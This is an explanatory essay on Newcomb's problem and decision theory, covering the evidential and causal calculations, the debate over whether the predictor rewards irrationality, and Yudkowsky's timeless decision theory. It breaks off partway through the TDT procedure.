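# Newcomb's problem, timeless and functional decision theory, and choosing on faith

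## Newcomb's problem and the two standard answers

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose among acts whose outcomes are uncertain. A predictor with an excellent record offers you two boxes. One is transparent and holds $1,000. The other is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). Before you came in, the predictor forecast your choice. It put the $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it forecast one-boxing and left the box empty if it forecast two-boxing. You know all of this except what the forecast was.

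Many people find it obvious that they should leave the $1,000, because those who do nearly always get a million. Many others find it obvious that they should take it, because the contents of the opaque box are already fixed and taking the extra $1,000 won't change them. Evidential decision theory (EDT), a general theory of rational choice, supports one-boxing, while its rival, causal decision theory (CDT), supports two-boxing. The argument between them has gone on for more than fifty years and has prompted newer theories that reject both EDT and CDT, including the one Eliezer Yudkowsky set out in *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010).

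### Origin and reception

William Newcomb, a theoretical physicist at the Lawrence Livermore Laboratory in California, invented the puzzle in 1960, according to the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*. Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002) recounts that the philosopher Robert Nozick learned of it at a cocktail party through a mutual friend, the mathematician David Kruskal. Nozick wrote about it in his dissertation and then in a 1969 paper, "Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice", which introduced it to philosophers generally. He had tried the puzzle on friends and students. Nearly all of them thought the answer was clear, but they split about evenly over what it was, and many thought the other half were "just being silly".

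The problem reached a wider public in July 1973, through Martin Gardner's column in *Scientific American*. Gardner received so many letters that he gave a second column the following year, *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, to Nozick to comment on them. Of the first 148 letters, 89 favoured taking only the opaque box and 37 favoured taking both. Five writers proposed some form of cheating, 13 thought the conditions impossible or inconsistent, and four argued that such a predictor could not exist. Isaac Asimov wrote that he would take both boxes without hesitation, to support free will and defy God, whom he took the predictor to be. Newcomb himself was a one-boxer and Nozick a rather lukewarm two-boxer. Unlike Gardner's readers, professional philosophers lean slightly towards taking both boxes. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, 39% chose two boxes and 31% chose one.

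### What makes it a real puzzle

The conflict between the two answers disappears if the predictor fills the opaque box only after watching you choose. Every decision theorist would then take one box, as Yudkowsky notes, because taking the second as well would cause the loss of the million. The statistician Radford Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, carefully lists what the puzzle needs. The predictor examines you, makes the forecast and fills the boxes, and after that nothing can change their contents. You start deliberating only then, with as much time as you like. The order matters because thinking you did before the forecast might have influenced it. The predictor is also an ordinary part of the physical world who cannot see the future directly, and causes do not run backwards in time.

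You must also know how accurate the predictor is, and the accuracy must be the same for people who take one box and people who take two. High overall accuracy is not enough, because the predictor must be able to tell the two groups apart. Slate observes that, with readers favouring one box by about five to two, an ordinary person could reach better than 70% accuracy by predicting one-boxing every time. But that person would be right about every one-boxer and wrong about every two-boxer, and the opaque box would always be full. Your choice would then be no evidence about its contents, and under both theories you should take both boxes.

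Finally, nothing you know about yourself should give you a reason to think the predictor is more or less reliable in your case, given your choice. Neal illustrates this with a story by three other writers, in which an oracle on a game show is right 99% of the time. The oracle asks a contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy, which she is. Her classmates all scoff at one-boxing, so she can work out before choosing that the opaque box is empty. Even an evidential theorist in her position would normally take both boxes.

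The problem also assumes that you care only about the money and that you play once, so you have no reputation to protect for later rounds. Nozick added that the opaque box stays empty if the predictor expects you to choose at random. He gave no figure for the predictor's accuracy and required only that you have "enormous confidence" in it. The calculations below use 99%.

### Expected utility and dominance

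Nozick's title refers to two principles, each of which looks harmless until the other contradicts it.

The principle of expected utility starts from a number, called a utility, that measures how much the agent wants a given outcome. In Newcomb's problem the number can simply be the dollars received. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, with each outcome weighted by its probability. If S1, S2 and so on are the states that the world might be in, then for an act A:

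EU(A) = P(S1 if A) × U(A and S1) + P(S2 if A) × U(A and S2) + …

A rational agent, on this principle, picks an act whose expected utility is at least as high as that of any other.

The dominance principle needs no probabilities. If one act has a better outcome than another in every state the world might be in, choose the better one. The payoffs in Newcomb's problem are these:

| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
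|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Two-boxing wins by $1,000 in each column, so it dominates.

But the dominance principle needs some restriction, as *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* shows with a student deciding whether to study for an exam. She reasons that studying would waste an evening whether she is going to pass or fail. Suppose passing is worth 1 to her if she studied and 5 if she did not, while failing is worth −8 if she studied and −2 if she did not. Not studying is then better whether she passes or fails. But studying raises her chance of passing from 20% to 90%, so its expected utility is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, while that of not studying is 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6. She should therefore study. Her mistake was to treat the result as fixed when studying affects whether she passes.

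So dominance applies only where the states are independent of the acts, and "independent" can mean two things. A state is probabilistically independent of an act if learning that the agent performed the act would not change the state's probability. It is causally independent if the act has no influence on it. The student's columns fail both tests, while those in Newcomb's problem fail only the probabilistic one, because your choice is strong evidence about the opaque box but has no effect on it. EDT and CDT differ over which kind of independence matters, and therefore over what "P(S if A)" means in the expected-utility formula.

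### The sums on each theory

EDT uses the ordinary conditional probability of the state given that you perform the act. As Yudkowsky paraphrases it, you should take the actions that you would be glad to hear you had taken. Given that you take one box, the probability that a 99% accurate predictor foresaw this and filled the opaque box is 0.99. Given that you take both, the opaque box is full only if the predictor was wrong, which has probability 0.01.

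- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

On EDT, then, one-boxing is better by $979,000.

Under CDT's causal reading, the phrase means the probability that the state would obtain if you performed the act. Robert Stalnaker suggested this reading in a letter to David Lewis in 1972, and Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed it in print, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*. Your act cannot alter what is in the opaque box, so the probability that it would be full if you took one box is the same as if you took both. Both probabilities equal p, your present probability that the box is full.

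- One box: p × $1,000,000 + (1 − p) × $0 = $1,000,000p
- Both boxes: p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = $1,000,000p + $1,000

The difference is $1,000 in favour of two-boxing, whatever probability p the agent assigns to the box being full. The predictor's accuracy enters the calculation only through its effect on p. CDT therefore agrees with dominance here, while EDT uses a probability of 0.01 that the box is full when evaluating two-boxing and 0.99 when evaluating one-boxing.

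Two-boxers illustrate their case by imagining a friend who helped fill the boxes and has agreed to signal which choice would leave you richer. The friend will signal "both" whether the opaque box is empty or full, so you know the advice before you get it. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* points out that this is awkward for EDT, which has you take one box even though you know that anyone who had all the facts would tell you to take two.

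One-boxers point to the track record, and many of Gardner's correspondents added that the dominance argument is a futile attempt to outwit the predictor. Nozick replied in Gardner's column that this was too simple, because the two-boxer fully expects to leave with only $1,000 and still thinks that taking both boxes is best. Two-boxers explain the poor result by saying that the predictor rewards irrationality, a defence that needs separate examination.

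### How good the predictor has to be

Nothing in the argument depends on 99%. Let R be the predictor's accuracy. On EDT one-boxing is worth R × $1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth $1,000 + (1 − R) × $1,000,000, because the two-boxer is sure of the visible $1,000 and finds the million only when the predictor errs. One-boxing comes out ahead when

R × 1,000,000 > 1,000 + (1 − R) × 1,000,000

2R × 1,000,000 > 1,001,000

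R > 0.5005

The two theories recommend different choices once the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%. Several of Gardner's readers worked out the same cutoff and thought it resolved the puzzle. More generally, with a visible sum K and a possible prize M, the threshold is 1/2 + K/(2M). If the prize is only ten times the visible sum, the threshold rises to 55%.

This low threshold makes the problem more realistic than it first appears, and Neal describes versions that someone could stage today. It also separates EDT from the intuitions that usually go with one-boxing. Nozick presumed that everyone would take both boxes if the predictor were right only 60% of the time. At that accuracy, EDT still favours one-boxing by a wide margin, since its expected value is $600,000, against $401,000 for two-boxing. Neal, himself a two-boxer about such cases, thinks Nozick was wrong and that many people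 would still take one box.

Slate reports Nozick's later observation that firm two-boxers will switch to one box if the visible sum falls to $1, and that nearly all one-boxers will switch to two if it rises to $900,000. Neither switch follows from the theories as stated. CDT still favours two boxes when the gain is only a dollar. When the visible sum is $900,000, EDT favours one box if the predictor is more than 95% accurate. At 99% accuracy, the expected payoff is $990,000 for one box and $910,000 for two. Nozick concluded that nobody has complete confidence in either argument and that both deserve some weight.

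### The chewing-gum case

The conflict in Newcomb's problem arises because the choice is correlated with something that affects the payoff but that the choice does not cause. Other problems share this feature, and decision theorists call them Newcomb-like. Someone who wants the million dollars might adopt EDT on the strength of Newcomb's problem alone, but in some other Newcomb-like problems the evidential answer is the one that looks foolish.

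Yudkowsky uses a medical example. A study finds that people who chew gum die of throat abscesses before the age of 50 far more often than people who do not. A second study finds the reason. Most chewers carry a gene, CGTA, which makes people prone to abscesses and also inclines them to chew gum. The gum itself helps, because the saliva it produces kills the bacteria that form the abscesses. The death rates are as follows:

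| | Chew gum | Don't chew gum |
|---|---|---|
| Gene present | 89% die | 99% die |
| Gene absent | 8% die | 11% die |

Chewing lowers your risk whichever row you are in. But chewers as a group die more often, because most of them are in the top row. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

The paper's headline figures for the first study, 90% of chewers dead and 10% of non-chewers, do not fit this table. The overall rate among chewers is an average of 89% and 8%, so it cannot reach 90%, and the rate among non-chewers is an average of 99% and 11%, so it cannot fall to 10%. The example survives the correction. Suppose that 95% of chewers and 5% of non-chewers carry the gene. Then the rates are

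- Chewers: 0.95 × 89% + 0.05 × 8% = about 85%
- Non-chewers: 0.05 × 99% + 0.95 × 11% = about 15%

Suppose you do not know whether you carry the gene and care only about staying alive. On its simplest reading, EDT compares your chance of dying given that you chew, 85%, with your chance given that you abstain, about 15%, so it recommends abstaining. A much weaker correlation would give the same result. If the split between the groups stays symmetric, EDT recommends abstaining whenever more than about 54% of chewers carry the gene.

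CDT holds fixed your probability g of having the gene, as it held p fixed before. If you chew, your risk is 0.89g + 0.08(1 − g), which is 0.08 + 0.81g. If you abstain, it is 0.99g + 0.11(1 − g), which is 0.11 + 0.88g. Chewing lowers your risk by 0.03 + 0.07g, which is between three and ten percentage points for any g, so according to CDT you should chew. If g is one half, for example, your risk is 48.5% if you chew and 55% if you abstain.

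Nearly everyone agrees with CDT that you should chew the gum in this case, because giving it up would mean refusing a medicine on the grounds that sick people tend to take it. The simple evidential calculation recommends against chewing, but some evidential theorists maintain that their theory, properly applied, also recommends it, a reply known as the tickle defence.

Nozick gave a similar case in his original paper and retold it for Gardner's readers. A man knows that his father was either S, who died in his thirties of a painful inherited disease, or T, who did not have it. The gene for the disease also inclines its carriers toward scholarship. The man somewhat prefers an academic career to professional baseball, but he reasons that choosing it would show that S was probably his father, so he chooses baseball to avoid the disease. His choice of career cannot change who his father was,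 and Nozick called the reasoning "perfectly wild".

But the contents of the opaque box are already settled too. Each standard theory treats the two cases alike. EDT, read simply, recommends taking one box and giving up the gum, while CDT recommends taking both boxes and chewing. Many people want to take one box and chew, which neither theory recommends. In Yudkowsky's admittedly small experience, this is the usual combination. In 1969, Nozick asked such people what difference between the cases explains why one should follow the dominance principle in the medical case but not with the boxes.

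He did not think silence would settle the matter in his favour. He wrote that anyone who uses a clear case to force a verdict in an unclear one must also explain why the second is less clear, and that the explanation must not itself be a reason for deciding the two differently. Gibbard and Harper held that the cases have the same structure. Anyone who would leave the $1,000 and still chew the gum has to find a difference that Gibbard and Harper missed.

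## Does the predictor reward irrationality?

One-boxers often ask two-boxers, "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" Gibbard and Harper (1978), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, gave the answer that most causal theorists still give. If someone is very good at predicting behaviour and pays well for predicted irrationality, irrational people will do well. On this view, the two-boxer's empty box results from the predictor's policy and has no bearing on which choice was rational.

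David Lewis developed the answer in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981). He wrote that two-boxers never turned down a million, because there was no million for them to have by the time they chose. The riches "were reserved for the irrational". He preferred to call irrationality "pre-rewarded", since "rewarded" suggests that the irrational act brings about the money. In *The Absurdity of Rational Choice*, Bourne and Caddick Bourne (2024) add that the predictor need not like irrationality, or even be an agent. They also point out that two-boxers can taunt one-boxers in return with "why ain't you richer?", since every one-boxer leaves $1,000 behind.

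### What average wealth can show

The one-boxers' question is a compressed argument. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, quotes a stepwise version by Arif Ahmed and Huw Price. With the unstated premise written in, it runs roughly as follows:

1. In Newcomb's problem, people who take one box leave with more money, on average, than people who take both.
2. Everyone who faces the problem knows this before choosing.
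3. If people who choose one option are known to end up richer, on average, than people who choose another, then it is irrational for someone who wants money to choose the other.
4. Therefore two-boxing is irrational.

Two-boxers accept the first two premises and reject the third.

Wells (2019), in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, tests that premise with a game he calls Bluecomb. The boxes are the same, but an observer looks at you the day before and puts the million in the opaque box if you seem to have blue eyes. Blue, who has blue eyes, always takes one box. Green, who has green eyes, always takes both. Every month Blue makes $1,000,000 and Green makes $1,000, yet Blue could have made $1,000 more each time by taking both boxes, and Green could not have done better. Both know their own eye colour, so even under EDT they should each take both boxes. If blue-eyed people generally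 play like Blue and the rest like Green, one-boxers will be much richer on average, and by premise 3 we would wrongly count Green as irrational.

Wells then supposes that Newcomb's predictor uses a brain scan and fills the box when the scan finds a neural property, E, that one-boxers tend to have and two-boxers tend to lack. One-boxers are then rich because of E, much as Blue is rich because of blue eyes.

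Rational choosers do sometimes end up richer. In another of Wells's games, a fair coin decides whether a box holds a cheque for $6,000 or a bill for $4,000, and players may take the box for free or pay $3,000 for it. On average, those who take it for free gain $1,000 and those who pay lose $2,000. Both groups find the cheque equally often, so the payers do worse only because of their own choice. Premise 3 is therefore plausible for people who had the same opportunities, but Wells denies that one-boxers and two-boxers did.

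The two-boxer in Gallow's dialogue *Riches and Rationality* proposes a way to make the opportunities equal. Take a predictor who is right 90% of the time and ask how each choice would do on average against each run of boxes:

| | Take one box | Take both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Opaque box full 90% of the time, as one-boxers find it | $900,000 | $901,000 |
| Opaque box full 10% of the time, as two-boxers find it | $100,000 | $101,000 |

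One-boxers compare $900,000 with $101,000, pairing each choice with the run of boxes that usually accompanies it. Two-boxers compare the figures within a row, where the run of boxes is the same for both choices and two-boxing is always ahead by $1,000. Gallow's two-boxer concludes that rationality shows in the wealth a person's choices create, not in the wealth the person ends up with.

Comparing within rows has its own problem, which is that it can make both choices look wrong. Suppose a predictor that is right 80% of the time hides $100 behind one of two doors, black or white, choosing the one it expects you not to open. If you always open the black door, you average $20, but you would have averaged $80 by opening the white door in the same games. The same is true with the colours swapped. Gallow's two-boxer therefore has to look for a more complicated rule.

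Ahmed, in *Frankfurt Cases and the Newcomb Problem*, calls the appeal to unequal opportunities the "opportunity defence" and argues that some philosophers are not entitled to it. In a Frankfurt case, a person does something willingly, but a bystander would have forced the same act at any sign that the person would do otherwise. Many philosophers hold that this person had no opportunity to act differently. Ahmed argues that anyone who agrees with them cannot also claim that poor two-boxers had no opportunity to get the million, since both cases involve a prediction of what the agent will do. He says a two-boxer can still keep the defence by holding that the person in the Frankfurt case did have certain opportunities.

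*Two-boxing is irrational* argues against two-boxing without using averages. It asks what you could be aiming at once you have decided to take both boxes. You cannot be aiming to get the most money, because you expect more from taking one. You can only be aiming to get more than you *would* get by taking one. The paper's principle is that such an aim justifies an act only if it gives rise to an ordinary aim about what will actually happen. For example, a businessman obsessed with outdoing a rival who would have made $1 million has an ordinary aim, to make more than $1 million, and so has a reason to refuse an easy $900,000. The two-boxer's aim gives rise to no ordinary aim that favours taking both. But a two-boxer has little reason to accept the principle. Lewis said openly that two-boxers are persuaded by counterfactuals, or claims about what would have happened otherwise, and the principle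 denies that these can justify a choice by themselves.

### Evidential theorists can lose too

Gibbard and Harper also replied with a variant in which you open the opaque box before deciding whether to take the $1,000. Of a million subjects, 10,000 find a million dollars, and only 100 of these also take the $1,000. They all should, under EDT as well as CDT, because your choice is no evidence about contents you have already seen. So nearly everyone who gets rich is irrational under both theories. Gibbard and Harper thought it absurd to refuse visible money on the grounds that refusers tend to be millionaires. They reasoned that if the argument from riches fails here, it must also be flawed in the original problem.

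EDT also does worse than CDT in some cases. Wolfgang Schwarz (2021), in his own *Why ain'cha rich?*, retells one from Frank Arntzenius. The Yankees beat the Red Sox 90% of the time. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before you bet, a perfect predictor tells you whether your bet will win. Whichever you hear, the Red Sox bet looks better, because it wins more if you are going to win and loses less if you are going to lose. Someone who follows EDT therefore always bets on the Red Sox and loses an average of 70 cents a game, while someone who follows CDT bets on the Yankees and gains an average of 70 cents.

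Ahmed, who defends EDT, replies that the argument concerns what an agent can foresee from the evidence they have when choosing. Someone who has heard that their bet will win can foresee a larger gain from betting on the Red Sox, and someone looking into an empty box cannot foresee a million from any choice.

Lewis had already shown that evidential theorists can hold such a position consistently. He imagined a predictor who instead leaves the million only for people he expects to choose irrationally by EDT's standard. Let d be the probability of the million given one-boxing, minus its probability given two-boxing. EDT favours one box when d is above 0.001 ($1,000 divided by $1,000,000).

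- If d is below 0.001, one-boxing is irrational on EDT, so the predictor pays for it. But then d is close to 1.
- If d is above 0.001, two-boxing is irrational on EDT, so the predictor pays for that. But then d is close to −1.
- If d is exactly 0.001, neither choice is irrational and the predictor never pays. But then d is 0.

No predictor can convincingly announce a large reward for a choice that is irrational on EDT, because the announcement would make that choice rational on EDT. Evidential theorists can therefore never expect, while choosing, that the rational option will cost them a fortune, whereas two-boxers do expect this in Newcomb's problem. Lewis had hoped to show that everyone must admit that a predictor could enrich the irrational, but he conceded that one-boxers can consistently deny it and called the result a standoff.

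Wells tried to break the standoff by adding a light and a predictor to his coin game. He arranges the light so that an agent who follows EDT would pay for the box after seeing the light, whether it is on or off. She knows beforehand that paying is a losing policy, so she spends $2,000 to avoid looking and then takes the box for free. On average she loses $1,000, while an agent who follows CDT gains $1,000. The coin alone determines what is in the box, so both agents had the same chances. Ahmed (2020), in *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere*, denies this. He distinguishes four problems that Wells's example might describe and argues that EDT does at least as well as CDT in each. According to Weatherson, part of Ahmed's complaint is that the two agents start with different evidence about how they will choose later. Weatherson replies that this complaint would also undermine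 the argument against two-boxers, since a one-boxer expects a full box and a two-boxer expects an empty one.

Weatherson constructs a game in which EDT averages 42 units and one version of CDT averages 127. Lowering one payoff from 400 to anything below 60 would give EDT the higher average, although that payoff is irrelevant to the only choice on which the two theories differ. He concludes that evidential theorists cannot coherently use the argument from riches. He leaves open whether the argument is available to theories that reject the step-by-step evaluation of acts that EDT and CDT share.

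Schwarz's criticism covers those theories as well. Differences in wealth matter only between people who face the same choice, and the theories differ on when two choices are the same. For Schwarz, a two-boxer, they are the same only if everything outside the agent's control is the same, including what is in the box. Ahmed requires only that the agents have the same information. Under functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published in 2017, a person who sees a full transparent box and one who sees an empty box face the same problem. Schwarz admits that he has no neutral defence of his standard and thinks nobody else has one either.

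### Rewarding a trait and rewarding a choice

Yudkowsky agrees that a predictor could reward irrationality but denies that Newcomb's predictor does. He presents two-boxers as seeing no difference between this predictor and a superintelligence that pays a million dollars to people who believe the sky is green. You might want that belief for the money, but the money would not make it reasonable. *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality* (2008) also describes a being who pays carriers of a particular gene, and another who pays people for choosing by alphabetical order but pays nothing to those who choose the same option for a different reason. Newcomb's predictor pays everyone it expects to take one box, including someone who takes whichever option comes first alphabetically in English.

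Yudkowsky's 2010 paper on timeless decision theory (TDT) has a harsher version. A superintelligence will kill your daughter unless you choose between two boxes alphabetically. It reads your thoughts, and it will still kill her if you take the first box because you worked out that this would save her. An agent able to rewrite its own code should adopt the alphabetical rule for the occasion. Yudkowsky does not think this counts in favour of deciding alphabetically, because the problem favours one procedure whichever box it chooses.

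The causal theorist James Joyce wrote a dialogue between Rachel, who takes the extra $1,000, and Irene, who refuses it and is rich. Rachel admits that she would like to be the type who refuses. Joyce explains that she is wishing for Irene's options, not approving of her choice. Yudkowsky answers that Rachel envies only Irene's choice to take one box, not her genes or her reasons. He thinks a rational person never envies someone a mere choice, since she can make the same choice herself. Rachel can still object that by the time she chooses, copying Irene's act won't get her Irene's full box.

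Yudkowsky's distinction also gives an answer to Nozick's question of how Newcomb's problem differs from the medical cases. In the chewing-gum case, two people who make the same decision run very different risks if only one of them carries the gene. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor treats everyone who decides on one box the same way. Even a causal theorist would commit to one-boxing before the prediction if she could, because this would cause the predictor to fill the box, but she would have no reason to swear off gum.

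### Four kinds of problem

Yudkowsky calls a problem *decision-determined* if the rule that sets each agent's payoff refers to nothing about the agent except which decision the agent makes, in a choice that actually comes up at some point in the problem. The rule can't refer to the agent's genes, age or method of reasoning, but it can include chance, so a problem whose predictor makes random errors 10% of the time still qualifies. In Newcomb's problem the rule uses the decision twice, once when the predictor fills the box and again when the agent takes one box or two. Nozick's original version narrowly fails to qualify because of its rule against choosing at random.

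A record of past outcomes is not enough to show that a problem is of this kind. Suppose everyone who took one vaccine was ill for a week and everyone who took a second vaccine was ill for a month. Everyone in the second group may have carried a gene that causes a bad reaction to the second vaccine, and that vaccine may be the better choice for people without the gene.

A narrower class is that of *action-determined* problems, in which the rule mentions only acts that the agent has already performed. No agent can systematically do better than CDT on these. In 2013 Yudkowsky extended the classification in a comment under *Why do theists, undergrads, and Less Wrongers favor one-boxing on Newcomb?*, a post on the forum LessWrong. He matched CDT, TDT and Wei Dai's updateless decision theory (UDT) to successively wider classes. UDT evaluates policies, each of which assigns an act to every observation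 the agent might make. FDT belongs beside UDT in the table, and the last row lists the problems that Yudkowsky excludes.

| What the payoff depends on | Example | Theories that handle it |
|---|---|---|
| The physical act | The predictor fills the box after watching you choose | CDT, TDT, UDT, FDT |
| The decision in the situation you actually meet | Newcomb's problem | TDT, UDT, FDT |
| Your whole policy, including acts in situations that never arise | Newcomb's problem with both boxes transparent | UDT, FDT |
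| The reasons or procedure behind your choice | The daughter and the alphabetical rule | None |

Derek Parfit's story of the hitchhiker also belongs in the third row. A driver who is a good judge of character finds you stranded in the desert and will take you to town only if you are going to pay on arrival. If you would not pay, the driver leaves you there because of what you would have done in town, even though you never reach it. Yudkowsky's comment places this case outside TDT's class, although his 2010 paper had used it as the best intuitive reason for considering an agent's dispositions.

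### Is this standard of fairness neutral?

In the 2010 paper, Yudkowsky calls a problem fair if he would count an agent's poor results on it against the agent's rationality. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, informally call a problem fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on the agent's behaviour in the dilemma at hand. They agree that a predictor who scanned someone's brain and punished him for following CDT would be unfair. They write that Newcomb's predictor "doesn't punish rational agents; she punishes two-boxers."

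The test has the advantage of not mentioning any decision theory. One commenter under the LessWrong post suggested checking whether a problem can be stated without labels such as "CDT" or "TDT", and Newcomb's problem can. The test can also be used to answer two-boxers who say that they could just as easily invent a predictor who hates one-boxers' theories. That predictor would leave the box empty for anyone who held those theories, whichever choice they made.

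But the test does not settle which features of an agent count as behaviour and which count as background. Yudkowsky describes an ideal agent, Gloria, who knows the payoff of each decision and makes the one with the best payoff. Nobody can outperform her on decision-determined problems, but this follows from his definition of her, just as CDT's success on action-determined problems follows from his definition of them. The dispute is about which class of problems should measure rationality. A causal theorist holds that being someone who will take one box is a fact about you that was in place before you began to deliberate, so a predictor who pays for it is paying for a trait, like blue eyes. Wells's brain scan makes this reading natural, because the payoff then depends on E, and a person with E who took both boxes would get $1,001,000. Yudkowsky has to stipulate that the prediction depends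 on the decision itself, however the agent reaches it.

It is also unclear from the word "fair" how far down the table to go. Gibbard and Harper would stop at the first row, and TDT's own class stops at the second. Another LessWrong commenter imagined a choice between $1 and a second prize, which is $100 for agents who behaved differently from the best possible decision-maker in an earlier, unrelated test, and $2 for everyone else. The best decision-maker gets only $2, even though the prize depends only on behaviour. Counting only behaviour "in the dilemma at hand" excludes this case, but it requires a rule for where one dilemma ends and another begins, which is close to Schwarz's question about when two choices are the same. Yudkowsky and Soares treat a satisfactory formal definition of fairness as future work.

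Yudkowsky has a better argument that does not depend on fairness. People constantly guess what others will do from their faces, voices and past acts, and treat them accordingly. If how people treat you depends even slightly on what you are disposed to do, CDT leaves that dependence out of its calculations. An agent loses nothing by considering it in action-determined problems, where TDT and CDT agree. A causal agent who expects to meet such predictors, and who cares about results and not about being a causal agent, would therefore prefer to decide as Gloria does. Yudkowsky acknowledges that this does not prove CDT irrational. Joyce could accept all of it and still hold that the disposition most worth having sometimes leads to irrational acts.

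Gloria also starts with an advantage that real agents lack, a complete list of what follows from each decision. A usable theory has to explain how to draw up that list when the box is already full or empty.

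## How timeless decision theory chooses

Timeless decision theory is Yudkowsky's attempt to let an ordinary agent work out a list like Gloria's from a causal diagram, a tool he takes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. He adds a node to Pearl's diagrams for the result of the agent's deliberation, which the agent does not yet know.

### Seeing and doing

A causal diagram consists of variables, or nodes, and arrows that run from causes to their direct effects. Yudkowsky's example is a slippery pavement. The season affects whether it rains and whether the sprinkler is on. Rain and the sprinkler affect whether the pavement is wet, and wetness affects how slippery it is. Each node has a table of probabilities for its values, given the values of its direct causes. Multiplying the matching entries from each table gives the probability of any complete situation, such as a summer day with no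 rain, the sprinkler on, and the pavement wet and slippery.

Missing arrows are informative too. No arrow runs directly from the season to the slipperiness, so once you know that the pavement is wet, learning the season gives you no further information about how slippery it is. Statisticians say that wetness *screens off* slipperiness from the season.

Seeing a wet pavement should make you think it more likely that it has rained, but pouring a bucket of water over the pavement yourself should not. To work out the effects of pouring, you erase the arrows into the wetness node in the causal graph, set the node to "wet" and recalculate everything downstream. The probability of rain does not change. Pearl calls this an intervention and writes the result as P(rain | do(wet)), to distinguish it from the ordinary conditional probability P(rain | wet).

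Alex Altair's *A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems* (2013) uses this notation to cover both standard theories with one formula. Both theories pick the act with the highest expected utility, and they differ only in what they do to the diagram before calculating it. EDT leaves the diagram unchanged and uses P(outcome | act), while CDT erases the arrows into the act and uses P(outcome | do(act)).

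An ordinary diagram of Newcomb's problem starts with the agent's state of mind at 7 a.m., when the predictor examines her. One arrow runs from that state to the prediction, and another to her choice at 8 a.m. A third runs from the prediction to the contents of the opaque box. Her state of mind is a common cause of the choice and the contents, which is why they match. A causal agent erases the arrow into her choice, and then nothing connects the choice to the contents, so she takes both boxes.

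### What the ordinary diagram leaves out

Yudkowsky objects that this kind of diagram can get the probabilities wrong, even when no decision is involved. His example has two calculators, one in Mongolia and one on Neptune, each about to multiply 678 by 987. You have inspected every transistor in both and know that they work. You haven't done the multiplication, but you know the answer is either 669,186 or 669,168, and you think the two equally likely. The calculators will show their results at the same moment, and they are too far apart for any signal to pass between them before then.

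You have no idea which number will appear, but you are sure that both screens will show the same one. An ordinary causal diagram can connect the screens only through the calculators' physical history, such as the factory that made them both. But you already know the full state of each machine, so its history tells you nothing more about what it will show. The diagram therefore treats the two results as independent and gives each of the four combinations a probability of 25%. On those figures, a ticket that pays $100 if Mongolia shows 669,186 and Neptune shows 669,168 is worth $25, but Yudkowsky points out that you would not pay even ten cents for it.

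He fixes this by adding a node for the product itself, with an arrow to each screen. Your uncertainty is now in that one node, and the screens always agree. Altair calls this a *logical node* and shows algebraically that adding more physical common causes would not have the same effect, because the known states of the machines screen those off as well.

The new node represents a gap in your knowledge, since you know the state of the machines but have not worked out what result they will produce. Someone who saw every logical consequence of their beliefs would not need the node. Yudkowsky warns against picturing it as an abstract multiplication that acts on the world and lights up the digits.

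Yudkowsky then replaces the calculators with a person. Andy's mind runs on a computer, so an experimenter can copy it exactly. At 7 a.m. the predictor copies Andy and his surroundings, runs the copy through the whole experiment, and fills the opaque box if the copy takes only that box. Andy himself chooses at 8 a.m. Suppose you know Andy's complete state at 7 a.m. but cannot tell what he will choose, and you give each choice a 50% probability. The ordinary diagram gives a 25% probability that Andy takes only the opaque box and finds it empty. That could happen only if the same computation produced two different answers. Adding a node for the output of Andy's computation removes the impossible cases, just as the node for the product did with the calculators.

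The timeless diagram for Newcomb's problem therefore has these arrows:

- from the output of the agent's computation to her choice
- from the same output to the prediction
- from the prediction to the contents of the opaque box
- from the choice and the contents to the payoff

The agent's physical state in the morning also has arrows to the choice and the prediction, because it settles which computation they both reflect.

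The predictor might reach the agent's answer by a shortcut instead of copying the agent, just as Gauss, as a schoolboy, found the sum of the numbers from 1 to 100 without adding them one at a time. If the shortcut sometimes fails, Yudkowsky keeps the arrow from the output to the prediction and attaches a probability to it, such as 99%. He admits that this is somewhat ad hoc, since these diagrams suit physical mechanisms better than relations between mathematical facts.

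Yudkowsky also questions whether the causal theorist is consistent. Bob, who follows CDT, has watched a thousand games. Whenever he sees a player take one box, he expects the box to hold a million, and he is right. When his own turn comes, he switches to a diagram in which the choice and the contents are unconnected. "Why does Bob think he is a special case?" Yudkowsky asks. Bob can reply that watching a choice is different from making one, just as seeing a wet pavement is different from wetting it.

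The new diagram does not settle this dispute. Yudkowsky says that anyone can use it to calculate probabilities without adopting his theory of choice. An agent who follows causal decision theory could accept every arrow, then erase those leading into her physical act and take both boxes. The theories now disagree about which node a decision sets.

### The procedure

CDT sets the physical act, while TDT sets the output of the computation. Put together from Yudkowsky's informal description and Altair's more explicit one, the procedure is as follows:

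1. Draw a causal diagram of the situation.
2. Identify the computation that you are now carrying out in order to decide, and add a node for its unknown output. Draw arrows from this node to everything that depends on the output, including your own act, the acts of any copies and any prediction of what you will do.
3. Set the node to one of its possible outputs.
4. Follow the arrows to find the probability of each outcome, leaving everything that is not downstream of the node as it was.
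5. Multiply the utility of each outcome by its probability and add up the results.
6. Do the same for every other possible output, and then output the one with the highest total.

If N is the node and x is a possible output, the quantity to maximise is

EU(x) = P(o1 | do(N = x)) × U(o1) + P(o2 | do(N = x)) × U(o2) + …

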